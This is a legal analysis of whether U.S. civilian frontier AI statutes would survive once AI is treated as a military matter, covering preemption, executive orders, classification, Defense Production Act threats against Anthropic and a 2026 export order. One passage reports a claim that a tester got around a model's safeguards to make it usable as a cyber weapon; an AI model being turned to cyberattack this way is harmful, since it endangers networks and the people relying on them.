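# Whether frontier AI legislation would survive legal challenge once AI becomes a military matter

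## The question and the law needed to answer it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. A model that can repair a company's website can also find flaws in the software that runs a power grid, so legislators and security officials both want control over it. Legislators have begun to write civilian AI statutes, which regulate AI developers or users through ordinary agencies and courts rather than through the military. Defence and intelligence officials treat the same models as military assets or security threats. They use security powers, which are legal authorities that let the executive branch restrict or compel actions, or keep information secret, on national-security grounds.

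In the United States, a statute remains in force after officials announce that its subject has become a military matter, unless the legislature repeals it or a court holds it invalid. A developer that had to publish its safety plan before the announcement still has to publish it afterwards. But a statute in force can have little effect if officials stop enforcing it or if the facts that would prove a violation become secret. Whether frontier AI legislation would survive therefore depends on enforcement and access to evidence as well as on court rulings.

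### Five ways a civilian AI statute can fail

1. A court strikes the statute down as unconstitutional. The AI company xAI asked for this in December 2025, when it sued over a California law that makes developers disclose their training data.
2. Federal law preempts it, which means that federal law displaces a state law. A draft bill in Congress would do this to state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
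3. A court or an agency reads it not to reach military work. A duty to test "commercial" models, for instance, might not cover a version that a developer builds for the Air Force.
4. The executive waives it or declines to enforce it. An attorney general might never seek penalties from a developer whose model the armed forces depend on.
5. Nobody can enforce it, because the evidence is secret. A regulator may need a test score to show that a developer knowingly released a dangerous model, and the only copy may sit in a classified file.

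When a court strikes down a statute or finds it preempted, it issues a public opinion, and the losing side can appeal. When a statute fails because the government doesn't enforce it or because of secrecy, there is often no ruling, so the fact that a statute has never lost in court is weak evidence that it works.

### Constitution, statute, regulation, executive order

The federal Constitution is the highest law in the United States. It divides power among Congress, the President and the courts, and between the national government and the states. It also protects individual rights such as free speech. Statutes are laws passed by Congress for the whole country or by a state legislature for one state.

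An agency can issue a regulation only if a statute gives it the power to do so, however urgent the subject. President Trump asked the Federal Communications Commission, the telecommunications regulator, to consider a national reporting standard for AI. In *POTUS Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides for Vermont legislators, Sehgal (2026) noted that Congress has not given the commission clear authority over AI development.

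An executive order is a written instruction from the President to the officials who work under him. It binds those officials, but it can bind a private company only where the Constitution or a statute gives the President power over what that company does. It also lasts only as long as the sitting President wants it to. President Biden signed a broad order on AI safety on October 30, 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), whereas repealing a statute would have required both houses of Congress.

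The same limits apply to Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025 against state AI laws. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a law firm's guide, says that the order does not itself preempt, repeal or invalidate any state law. In it, Trump directed agencies to work on lawsuits, guidance and conditions on federal funding.

Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law supreme over state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, and courts can also infer preemption, for example where nobody could obey both the state and federal rules. Federal law can preempt only state law, so preemption is a serious danger to a California statute, but a President would have to attack an Act of Congress on other grounds.

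Deference is a court's practice of accepting the executive's judgment instead of making its own. If officials tell a judge that a foreign intelligence service could use a certain model to break into military networks, the judge may well accept the claim, having no technical tests or intelligence reports to check it against. The judge has less reason to defer to officials on what a statute means, because interpreting statutes is a judge's job. Many disputes over security powers involve both kinds of question, and the government's lawyer will usually try to present the case as one about danger, while the other side presents it as one about what the law says.

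### Who would bring the challenge, and what they would argue

The most likely challenger is a company that wants to escape a duty. It would argue that the statute violates its constitutional rights, usually its freedom of speech or its property in trade secrets. In the California case, xAI attacked what its complaint called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). On April 9, 2026, the company sued again over a Colorado law that would have required developers and users of AI to guard against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI output that leads to decisions disfavouring certain groups. Trade secrets and discrimination have no special link to the armed forces, but a company with defence contracts could also argue that obeying a disclosure duty would show an adversary what American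 forces can do.

The federal government can also sue a state. On January 9, 2026, the Attorney General set up a team of government lawyers whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the President's policy of light national regulation. The memorandum creating the team, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), lists as grounds for a challenge that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful".

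When the department joined xAI's Colorado suit in April, it instead argued that the law compelled and authorised discrimination by race and sex, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. This, it claimed, violated the Equal Protection Clause, the constitutional ban on unequal treatment by the state. Colorado had repealed the law by July, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026), so the case is better evidence of how the department will argue than of whether a court will agree.

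The administration cites national security in its case against state laws, but mostly when addressing Congress. In its proposals for federal legislation, the White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, and concludes that states should not regulate it, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. That argument gives Congress a reason to pass a preemption statute, but until Congress does, it gives a judge much less basis for ruling against state laws. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) expects the administration's legal theories to meet significant obstacles in court.

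A President could go further and claim power directly from the Constitution. Article II gives the President the executive power and makes him commander in chief of the armed forces. He could argue that Congress may fund and regulate the military but may not direct how its commander uses a particular weapon or force him to reveal military secrets, and that a statute is invalid to the extent that it does either. A President might make this argument during a conflict if Congress had barred the armed forces from using a new model until a civilian agency approved it.

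A weaker version of the claim is already in use. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out that the administration is trying to restrain state AI laws through Article II powers, without a preemption statute from Congress. The task force's existence therefore doesn't change anyone's legal duties. Those change only if the Commerce Department refers a state law to the task force, the Justice Department sues, and a court grants an injunction. The bolder claim is that a President may disregard an Act of Congress on frontier AI, but so far there has been no such Act to disregard.

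### The law in force in December 2026

Congress has passed no general statute on frontier AI developers, although several bills are pending. The American statutes aimed at them are state laws, chiefly California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, and the European Union has its AI Act. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus in the state laws and bills that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. The closest thing to a federal frontier AI regime is an executive order, which is voluntary for developers.

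### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns ordinary cyber defence. Agencies must harden their own networks, and the Treasury must lead a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. Section 3, the part that matters for civilian statutes, gave officials 60 days to build two things.

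One is a classified benchmarking process that tests how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. This process sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not otherwise define. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that breaks and protects codes, makes the decision and must consult several other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

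The other is a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can help choose those partners. The government's access comes with conditions on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and nondisclosure.

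Under section 3(c) of the order, nobody may read section 3 as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. This limit covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves whatever authority other laws already give to agencies, so the government might still be able to block a release under those laws. Section 5 also denies everyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue on the strength of section 3(c) alone. In practice, the administration had already required the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities by early July. The Congressional Research Service suggests Congress may want to weigh that action alongside the voluntary scheme.

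The service, which advises Congress, warns that major developers may decline to join the scheme, that the criteria may cover too few models, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It also compares covered frontier models to sensors, lasers and other technologies with both civilian and military uses, which many countries already subject to export controls. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses how elaborate a process the order sets up for something "voluntary in form", with secret NSA benchmarks and a review window that the government manages. That emphasis seems right, because a later President or Congress could make participation compulsory without having to invent the tests.

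The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August but declined to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the tests and the threshold for coverage are classified. The order does not classify the framework itself, but an official explained that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

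The public knows about the framework's contents from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers only closed models, those whose developers do not release the underlying files, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks, but it does not clearly define either criterion. During the review period, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs of who used it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, while much of the industry still did not know which models it covered. The text was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

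None of this displaces a state law. The order mentions states only as recipients of security tools and services, and it doesn't address preemption. It will probably affect civilian statutes by limiting the evidence available to regulators. If the best measurement of a model's hacking ability is an NSA score, a developer that has seen the score may not be free to give it to a state regulator, and the regulator may be unable to prove what the developer knew. Federal agencies that rely on a model also have a reason to resist civilian rules that would delay it. Three days after the order, Trump issued NSPM-11, a memorandum directing national-security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

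### The order of the tests

Suppose a state requires developers to report dangerous capabilities to a state office, and a federal official writes to one developer telling it not to disclose such a finding. The developer's lawyer would first ask which security power the letter relies on, because an export control, a contract term and a secrecy order carry different limits. The lawyer would then check whether Congress granted that power and whether the grant covers this use. If not, the developer may win without a constitutional argument. Finally, the lawyer would consider how to get the letter before a judge and how far that judge would defer to the official.

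If the civilian law is a federal statute, the lawyer next asks whether the President can set it aside. If it is a state statute like this one, the lawyer asks whether federal law displaces it. The lawyer then considers free speech, because the First Amendment can stop the government from gagging people or requiring a licence to publish, even where Congress has authorised it. Finally, the lawyer asks whether the state office could still prove a breach if the key evidence is classified.

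Someone drafting a new statute would apply the same tests in advance. The drafter would also look at how civilian law fared when nuclear, biological and satellite technology became security matters, and at the military exclusion that the European Union wrote into the AI Act.

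## Finding which security power the government has used

Each security power in American law comes from a particular statute or executive order, which sets out when officials may use it and on whom. American law has no general category of "military issues" that carries its own powers.

A developer's obligations on receiving a letter from Washington depend on which security power the letter cites. If it cites the Defense Production Act, the developer may have to fill a government order ahead of its other customers' orders. If it cites the arms-export rules, the developer may need a licence before it sends files abroad. A letter that cites no power is a request that the developer can refuse, although a company hoping to sell to the Pentagon may not want to.

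| Power | Whom it binds | Maximum criminal penalty | Effect on a civilian AI statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (Executive Order 13526) | Officials, contractors and others with authorised access to government secrets | 10 years in prison, under the Espionage Act | Hides information |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Patent applicants, and others who know of the secrecy order | 2 years and $10,000 | Usually nothing; can conflict with a duty to publish |
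| Defense Production Act, orders for goods and services | Companies able to supply what the government wants | 1 year and $10,000 | Can create a conflict |
| Defense Production Act, demands for information | Anyone holding relevant records | 1 year and $10,000 | Adds a duty |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | People and property under US jurisdiction, where there is a foreign interest | 20 years and $1 million | Usually nothing; can conflict with a duty to give foreigners access |
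| Arms Export Control Act | Makers and exporters of listed military items | 20 years and $1 million per violation | Hides information and can conflict with a duty to publish |

Separate statutes cover exports of dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses, and the exclusion of risky suppliers from government systems.

### Classification

Classification is the government's formal marking of information as secret, which limits who may see it. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets four conditions for classifying information. An official with classification authority must make the decision. The information must be "owned by, produced by or for, or … under the control of" the federal government. It must concern a listed subject, such as scientific and technological matters relating to national security. The official must also expect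 disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage.

Much knowledge about frontier AI would meet the last two conditions, so the rule about ownership and control is a private lab's main protection. If a developer's staff discover on the company's own computers that their model can break into a power station's control system, the order gives no official the power to classify the finding, however dangerous, because the government did not produce it and does not control it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal obstacles to restricting dangerous AI, conclude that Congress would have to pass new legislation before an agency could classify private AI research. Their model for such legislation is the Atomic Energy Act, under which some nuclear information is secret even if a private person produced it.

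But if the developer lends the same model to the NSA for testing, the agency's score is government information, and officials can classify it. They can also classify the result if the Air Force pays the developer to run the test, because the developer has then produced it for the government. Some companies do both government and commercial work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic holds a Top Secret facility clearance, which it received after 18 months of vetting, and the Pentagon has used its "Claude Gov" models, built for national-security users, since March 2025. At such a company, one team's test results may be classified while another team's results on a similar commercial model are not.

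The outcome is less clear when an engineer reads a classified briefing about a model's hacking ability and then designs a company test that reproduces the finding. The government would argue that the engineer has restated its secret in a new form, which the order still treats as classified. The company would answer that its own staff produced the result with its own model. Who is right probably depends on how much the engineer took from the briefing, and companies can strengthen their case by running and dating their own tests before they accept a briefing.

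A civilian reporting duty still covers the developer's own test results, but the developer can't lawfully include the NSA's score. The order also forbids officials from classifying information to conceal a violation of law or prevent embarrassment. That rule is of limited use to a state regulator without clearance, who can't read the file to see why officials classified it.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

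The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 reaches privately funded work, but only through the patent system. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents must order the applicant to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. In peacetime the order lasts up to a year, and the agency can have it renewed repeatedly. An applicant who publishes anyway may be prosecuted and may lose the right to a patent. The applicant can seek compensation for damage the order causes.

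The Invention Secrecy Act applies to inventions in patent applications, so it does not cover training methods that a developer keeps as trade secrets. It also does not cover a list of a model's dangerous abilities, because the list is not an invention. The Act could still matter if, for instance, a developer applied to patent a method of protecting model files from theft and a civilian statute required it to publish its security measures. A secrecy order would stop the developer from describing that method, but it could still publish its other security measures.

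### Defense Production Act orders

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to direct industry towards military needs. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, the original Act had seven parts, but Congress let four expire in 1953, including the power to requisition property. The government can therefore no longer use the Act to directly seize a developer's computers or model files. Of the three remaining parts, Title III lets the government pay companies to expand production, which puts little pressure on a developer that doesn't want the money. Title I lets the President place orders that companies must fill, and Title VII includes the power to demand information.

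The President can use Title I without a war or declared emergency, whenever he "deems [it] necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Presidents have interpreted "national defense" broadly throughout the Act. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, criticises administrations of both parties for using an "ever-expanding definition" to subsidise favoured industries. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (October 2026) described money from the Act going to a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. If a gas pipeline counts as national defence, a model that finds flaws in military networks almost certainly does too, so a developer would do better to argue about what the government is ordering than about whether the model counts.

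The most common order is a priority order. An agency puts a rating on its purchase, and the supplier must fill that purchase before unrated ones. An AI company would have to serve the government first when computing capacity is short. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this power as well established and notes that agencies already use it for software. A priority order would rarely conflict with a civilian statute, because the government is buying the same product as everyone else. A conflict could arise if a statute made developers wait 60 days after a safety test before supplying a new model and the Army needed the model sooner.

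Title I also lets the President make a company accept a contract and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on conditions that he chooses. The government used the allocation power in the Korean War to ration metals such as aluminium and copper. It has seldom used the power since, though both the Trump and Biden administrations redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Courts have therefore had few chances to say how far the power goes.

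Commerce Department regulations give companies some grounds for refusing a rated order. A company may normally reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. It may also refuse to hand over an item it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years, which could protect a model that a developer has never released. But Commerce can direct a company to accept an order it could otherwise refuse on these grounds.

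The statute also limits controls on the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. Before imposing them, the President must find that the material is scarce and critical, and that the government can't meet defence needs without seriously disrupting that market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) presents these findings as conditions for using Title I in general, but the government could argue from the statute's wording that an order to one developer for one model does not need them.

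### The threat to Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the Pentagon wanted to use the company's model, Claude, for "all lawful uses". Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products on security grounds, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions.

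Rozenshtein distinguishes two orders the government might have given. The first would have required Anthropic to supply its existing model without the two contractual restrictions. The government would argue that this is the same product on different terms, and that the allocation power expressly covers conditions. Anthropic would argue that the restrictions are part of the service, and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government, but he quotes another analyst, Charlie Bullock, who says neither argument is "a slam dunk".

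The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later set out facts that help both sides. The restrictions on military use were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, so removing them would have left the model unchanged. That supports the government's description of the order. But the two restrictions had been in the Pentagon's terms from the start, which makes them look like regular terms of sale. Under the ordinary regulations, Anthropic could have refused a buyer who rejected them, unless Commerce stepped in.

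The government could also have ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it no longer resisted certain requests. This looks much more like an order for a new product. Government agencies have claimed that they can compel a company to make something it does not ordinarily sell. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, replies that Congress would have stated such a power clearly if it had meant to grant it. The government's best textual argument is that the Act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item. Rozenshtein compares the problem to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which one magistrate judge refused to order. But the FBI relied on a much vaguer statute, so the Pentagon would start from a stronger position.

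No court had to choose between these readings. Lawfare reported that by February 27 the administration had apparently dropped the production threat in favour of the supply-chain designation. In August the California court found the two threats hard to reconcile, since an order under the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim had objected at the time. Warren said Congress had not passed the Act as a tool "to extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

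The episode is thus weak evidence of what Title I permits, but it is more informative about how officials can use it. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behaviour. If a company gives way in such a negotiation, there is no order for anyone to challenge.

A formal order could conflict with a civilian statute. If a state required every developer to keep certain safeguards in its models, and the Pentagon ordered a version without them, the developer could not obey both. Under the Act, nobody is liable for damages or penalties for anything done as a direct or indirect result of complying with an order under it, even if a court later holds the order invalid. A developer could raise that defence against a state fine for removing the safeguards, but the defence would not excuse an unrelated failure, such as never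 publishing a safety plan, because complying with the order did not cause it.

### Defense Production Act demands for information

Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government require reports, inspect records and issue subpoenas to administer the Act. President Biden relied on this power in his 2023 order on AI safety. The order required companies training models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to tell the government about their training plans, their protections for the model files, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously. The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order.

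The revocation ended the reporting programme but left the statutory power behind it in place. A later President could issue a similar demand without going to Congress, though critics would again say it stretched the Act. Republicans called even Biden's reporting requirement "overreach", and it was far milder than what Hegseth threatened.

Such a demand mostly adds a duty to report to Commerce, on top of reporting to whatever office the civilian statute names. The Act restricts officials from disclosing what a company has submitted in confidence, so a state might not get the test results from the federal government. But the confidentiality rule does not stop the company from giving the state the same results.

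### Whether the Defense Production Act is still in force

As of December 5, 2026, the Act is in force in its existing form, but most of it will expire on December 11 unless Congress extends it. Congress has always given the Act an expiry date. The latest extension, in section 2004 of a temporary funding law, moved that date from September 30 (Congressional Record, 2026). The President signed the law on September 2 (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*).

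Most of the Act's powers could lapse again, as they did from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. According to *Defense Production Act Lapse*, an alert from the law firm Haynes Boone, the loss of authority to issue priority ratings probably had the widest effect on government contractors in the second lapse. Four sections never expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes. They include the liability shield and a section that gives companies some protection from antitrust law when they make voluntary agreements for national defence. A developer that receives an order should therefore check whether it was issued during a lapse before disputing its contents.

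A pending House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 30, 2031 and narrow Title I so that the President could use the priority power only for a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but by mid-August it had no Senate counterpart. The new condition would be a modest obstacle, because a President can declare a national emergency by proclamation. But a President who wanted to give Anthropic such an order would still have to identify an emergency publicly first.

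### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 requires the President to declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The President may then block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Presidents mostly use the Act for sanctions, but in August 2023 President Biden used it to restrict American investment in Chinese companies that develop certain AI systems.

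The Act's requirement of a foreign element limits its effect on a domestic AI law. If an American developer sells a model to American hospitals, the government must find a foreign interest in the transaction before it can intervene. A foreign investor might be enough, since officials have traditionally read "interest" broadly. But the threat must also come largely from abroad, so the Act is poorly suited to concerns that a model will malfunction in an American power grid.

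Congress also exempted most exports of information and informational materials, such as books and films, from the President's control. A developer that publishes model files for anyone to download would probably invoke that exemption, and the government would reply that working software is more than information. In *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, Massey (2025), a Marine Corps lawyer, argues that the government should close a related gap. People can use open-source software without entering into any transaction, so rules on investment can miss that use altogether.

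An emergency order would therefore leave most civilian duties unchanged. A developer barred from dealing with a Chinese company can still publish a safety plan in California. The order would conflict with a statute that required the developer to open its models to outside auditors if one of them was a foreign firm under sanctions. The developer would have to refuse that auditor, and this Act, too, protects people from liability for complying with it in good faith.

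### Arms-export rules

Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the President controls exports of "defense articles" and "defense services". The State Department lists these on the United States Munitions List. Companies that make listed items must register with the department even if they never export, and need a licence or an exemption to send the items abroad. The rules also cover technical data, such as information needed to design or operate a listed weapon. Showing that data to a foreign employee, even in a San Francisco office, counts as an export, commonly called a deemed export.

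The rules can cover software that a private person wrote without government help. In the 1990s the list included encryption software, and the State Department required a licence for Snuffle, an encryption program that Daniel Bernstein had written as an academic project. As Mark and Scher recount, Bernstein argued in court that the rules prevented him from teaching the program, presenting it at conferences or publishing it.

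AI software written specifically for a listed missile may already count as technical data. A general-purpose model is a harder case, but the department's policy is to list an item if it provides "a critical military or intelligence advantage". The department could therefore act on an official's view that AI has become a military matter by adding a model to the list. Congress has barred courts from reviewing that decision, although a developer could still argue that the listing doesn't describe its model or that the licence requirement violates free speech.

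A listing would leave some civilian duties intact and obstruct others. A developer could still give controlled technical data to a state official who is an American citizen, but would need permission to post it on a public website, where foreigners could read it. A listing would therefore interfere less with a statute that requires confidential filing with a regulator than with one that requires the developer to publish everything. The general parts of a safety plan, such as who in the company decides whether to release a model, are unlikely to be technical data, so the developer would still have to publish them.

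## Testing whether Congress granted that power

Once a developer's lawyer knows which security power a letter relies on, the lawyer can compare the order in the letter with the statute behind that power. If the official has gone further than Congress allowed, a court can set the order aside without deciding whether the AI model is dangerous or the order is unconstitutional.

### How a court reads the statute

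Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, federal judges had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if that reading was reasonable. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

An agency's view can still persuade a judge, especially if the agency adopted it early and has kept to it. Congress can also give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to impose "appropriate" controls. The judge then decides the limits of that discretion, and the agency chooses within those limits. *Loper Bright* did not change the deference judges give to an agency's findings of fact, so a judge who rejects the government's definition of "export" may still accept its finding that a model can write working attack code.

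*Loper Bright* interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies, but Congress exempted export controls from that Act's provisions on court review. A company can still argue that an export order exceeds the export control statute, though it may need another legal basis for suing. If a court hears the case, the judge will probably interpret the statute independently, since courts did that long before the Act existed.

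### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make decisions of vast economic or political importance. In 2023, the Supreme Court held that a power to "waive or modify" student-aid rules did not let the government cancel $430 billion of student debt.

The latest major case is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, which the Supreme Court decided on February 20, 2026. President Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a President "regulate" imports during a declared emergency. Six justices held that the Act does not authorise tariffs, but only three of them, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough. Justices Thomas, Alito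 and Kavanaugh dissented.

All six justices in the majority pointed out that the Act lists many powers without mentioning tariffs or duties. The government could not find another statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax, and no earlier President had used this Act to impose a tariff. Kagan added that the Act's nine verbs and eleven objects combine into 99 possible actions and that, apart from the disputed one, none raises revenue (May and Myers, 2026, *Modern Administrative Law, 2026 Supplement*).

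The holding would not help an AI company much if the President used the same Act to stop it from dealing with foreign customers. The Act expressly lets him "prevent or prohibit" transactions in which foreigners have an interest, and the Court declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports. The justices' method could be more useful to the company. They checked the government's reading against the neighbouring words and against what earlier officials had done.

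### Whether the doctrine applies to national security

In a concurring opinion that no other justice joined, Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the major questions doctrine "does not translate" to national security and foreign policy, The New Republic reported. The case, the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), was about the fees that telecommunications companies pay to subsidise phone and internet service.

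The argument for this view is that threats change faster than Congress can legislate. When Congress gives the President a broad security power, it probably chooses the broad wording deliberately, and a court would defeat that choice by requiring the law to mention each new danger specifically. The President also has some constitutional powers of his own in foreign affairs, whereas an agency regulating power stations has only the powers Congress gave it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, sided with Kavanaugh and noted that early Congresses often let the President regulate foreign commerce.

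The argument against a broad exception is that it would give the President the most room in the statutes where misuse could do the most damage. Roberts made a version of this point in *Learning Resources*, writing that just because a statute deals with major problems does not mean Congress meant to hand over every major power the text could possibly support.

But Roberts rejected the foreign-affairs exception on narrow grounds. He reasoned that the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose peacetime tariffs, and he left open whether the exception covers "other powers that implicate foreign affairs". Gorsuch agreed with the dissenters that the doctrine does not apply when a President uses only his own constitutional powers. Thomas and Alito joined Kavanaugh's dissent, so three justices support an exception, three rejected it for tariffs, and three did not use the doctrine at all.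 The Court therefore has no majority on whether the doctrine applies to a security order about AI.

The disagreement may matter less than it seems. Barrett treats the doctrine as part of ordinary reading. A reasonable reader expects Congress to make the biggest decisions itself, so vague words are weak evidence that it delegated one. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, concludes from the opinions that a majority of the Court, and perhaps everyone except Gorsuch, supports her approach. A developer's lawyer should therefore argue mainly from the statute's text and history, which could win votes from both Kagan's group and Roberts's, and use the doctrine as a backup.

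### The June 2026 export order

The best test of these rules on frontier AI is an order that the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic on June 12, 2026. It was an is-informed letter, an unpublished notice that tells one company it now needs a licence for a specified export. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

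This letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest and most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals abroad, in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff, but not green-card holders. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

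*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the two sides' conflicting accounts of the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

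On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Commerce withdrew the order on June 30, 18 days after issuing it, although S&P Global (2026) later described the outcome as a partial reversal.

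### The two provisions that Commerce cited

Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute on exports of dual-use technology. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through detailed regulations.

The letter cited section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 (War and National Defense) of the U.S. Code, which requires the Commerce Secretary to control exports of emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The provision expressly allows "interim controls", such as informing one person that an export needs a licence, so Congress clearly authorised Commerce to use letters.

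But the provision covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Under that subsection, the President leads several departments, including Defense, State and Energy, in identifying the technologies that need control. The process must include a period for public comment. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether Commerce had followed this process. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one.

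That leaves Commerce in a weak position under section 4817 unless officials had already identified the technology in an earlier process. Its best argument is that "interim" controls would be useless if the public had to comment before each one. A judge could accept that but still note that Congress granted the interim power for technologies already on the list. Commerce could also rely on section 4813(a)(15), which requires it to maintain a process for notifying individual companies that they need a licence and does not mention emerging technologies.

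The letter also cited 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, a regulation that allows BIS to notify a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an export will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries. The regulation names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and adds others by reference to lists of embargoed states and state sponsors of terrorism.

The order was much wider than that, because it required a licence for a Canadian accountant as well as for a Russian intelligence officer. Commerce could reply that the officer can open an account through a company in Canada, and that Anthropic admitted it could not tell its users apart. This is a serious argument for covering more than the named countries, but a poor one for covering foreign employees whom Anthropic had identified and vetted. Commerce exempted those employees two weeks later. Mayer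 Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds a factual basis for the concern about foreign military intelligence but no precedent for restricting every foreigner in the world because of it.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Even if both provisions apply, they give Commerce power only over exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. If an engineer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check some code, the prompt goes to a server in the United States, which runs the model and sends back text. The model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the server.

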